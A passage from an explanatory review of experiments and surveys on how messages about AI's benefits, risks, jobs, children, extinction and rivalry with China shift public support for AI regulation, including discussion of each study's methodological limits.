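So a reminder of the rivalry can persuade some people to give up a little privacy for their own side. That doesn't show whether it would persuade Americans to give up safety rules. The poll by America's New Majority Project addresses that question more directly, but it did not randomise which respondents saw the China argument. Randomised tests of the argument are surprisingly hard to find, given how often politicians use it.

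### Support for AI and for regulating it

Researchers have paid more attention to messages about AI's benefits and risks in general. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed people single sentences, sometimes with pictures. The hopeful sentence mentioned that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and the frightening one mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one.

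Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave people mock news articles of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, education and public safety. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI in such areas by 0.80 points, and the one about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the one about benefits barely changed it.

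These effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The people who remained in the other groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which is the kind of difference random assignment is supposed to remove.

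Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans, only about AI's effects on the environment. A negative message increased support for regulation, while a positive message reduced it and increased support for government subsidies for adopting AI.

These results help explain a pattern in the polls. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want regulation, while political ideology makes no difference. A survey cannot show that seeing AI as a high risk makes people want regulation, since a cautious temperament could cause both. But the experiments randomly assigned some people to read about the risks, and those people became more favourable to regulation.

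A definition of AI can act as a frame. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions, part of a project that surveyed 8,255 American adults. Beforehand, some participants described AI as a sentient, autonomous being. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to focus on consciousness. Pollsters often begin with a definition of AI to help people who know little about it, and that definition may influence answers about loss of control.

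### Jobs, children and extinction as campaign messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

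Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but this also makes the scores only relative. There was no control group, and even someone who would never sign a petition about AI had to pick a best message each time. The scores can't show that the jobs messages would mobilise anyone, or that the extinction messages would put people off. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could shift its average considerably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of a message about an AI therapist. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning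 that people chose the other two as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues go well beyond these scores when they argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has shown that they apply to AI. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more worried about catastrophe after reading about it, so they evidently did not dismiss the message entirely.

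The second part of the argument is that campaigns on jobs and children would make AI a more salient political issue, and legislators would respond with rules such as safety testing and outside audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that it might not work, because a campaign about chatbots and children could lead only to an age limit.

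In their own focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job loss, the highest-scoring theme, may therefore be a poor way to get people to write to their representatives.

The events of September 2026 count somewhat against the argument, since a warning of extinction led senators to start negotiating within days. But the paper was about lasting public pressure, and the Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, roughly as Trippenbach and colleagues would have expected.

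### One short text against years of coverage

Most of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes of reading. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Zhang and Dafoe reported following up with their participants, so the effects could have vanished by the next day. Some kinds of material may have longer-lasting effects. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces and videos, and cited research on other subjects that found long-lasting effects from opinion pieces.

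Years of coverage could have had a large effect on opinion even if an experiment finds a small one. By 2024 the control groups had also lived through ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, so Hoes and Gilardi measured only the added effect of five more headlines. If earlier coverage had already frightened everyone it could frighten, those headlines would do little, and the experiment would miss most of the news's influence.

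Other features of an experiment probably exaggerate the effect. Participants are paid to read a text they might otherwise have scrolled past, and they usually see only one side. In September 2026, by contrast, Americans heard warnings about extinction and about China at the same time. None of these experiments shows how people respond to both arguments together.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in studies for money. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair even among volunteers, so the sample matters less than it would in an ordinary poll. But people who never do online surveys, and who may use AI less, might respond differently.

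Repeated surveys can cover the months and years that experiments leave out. Researchers who also count news stories over the same period could look for a moral panic, in which media coverage drives fear far beyond the actual danger. Worry should then rise after coverage does and fall once journalists move on. Surveys are weaker evidence about causes, because a new product and the news about it tend to arrive together, but they can still count against a theory. In Pew's yearly surveys, for instance, concern stayed high after 2023, which does not look like a short-lived panic.
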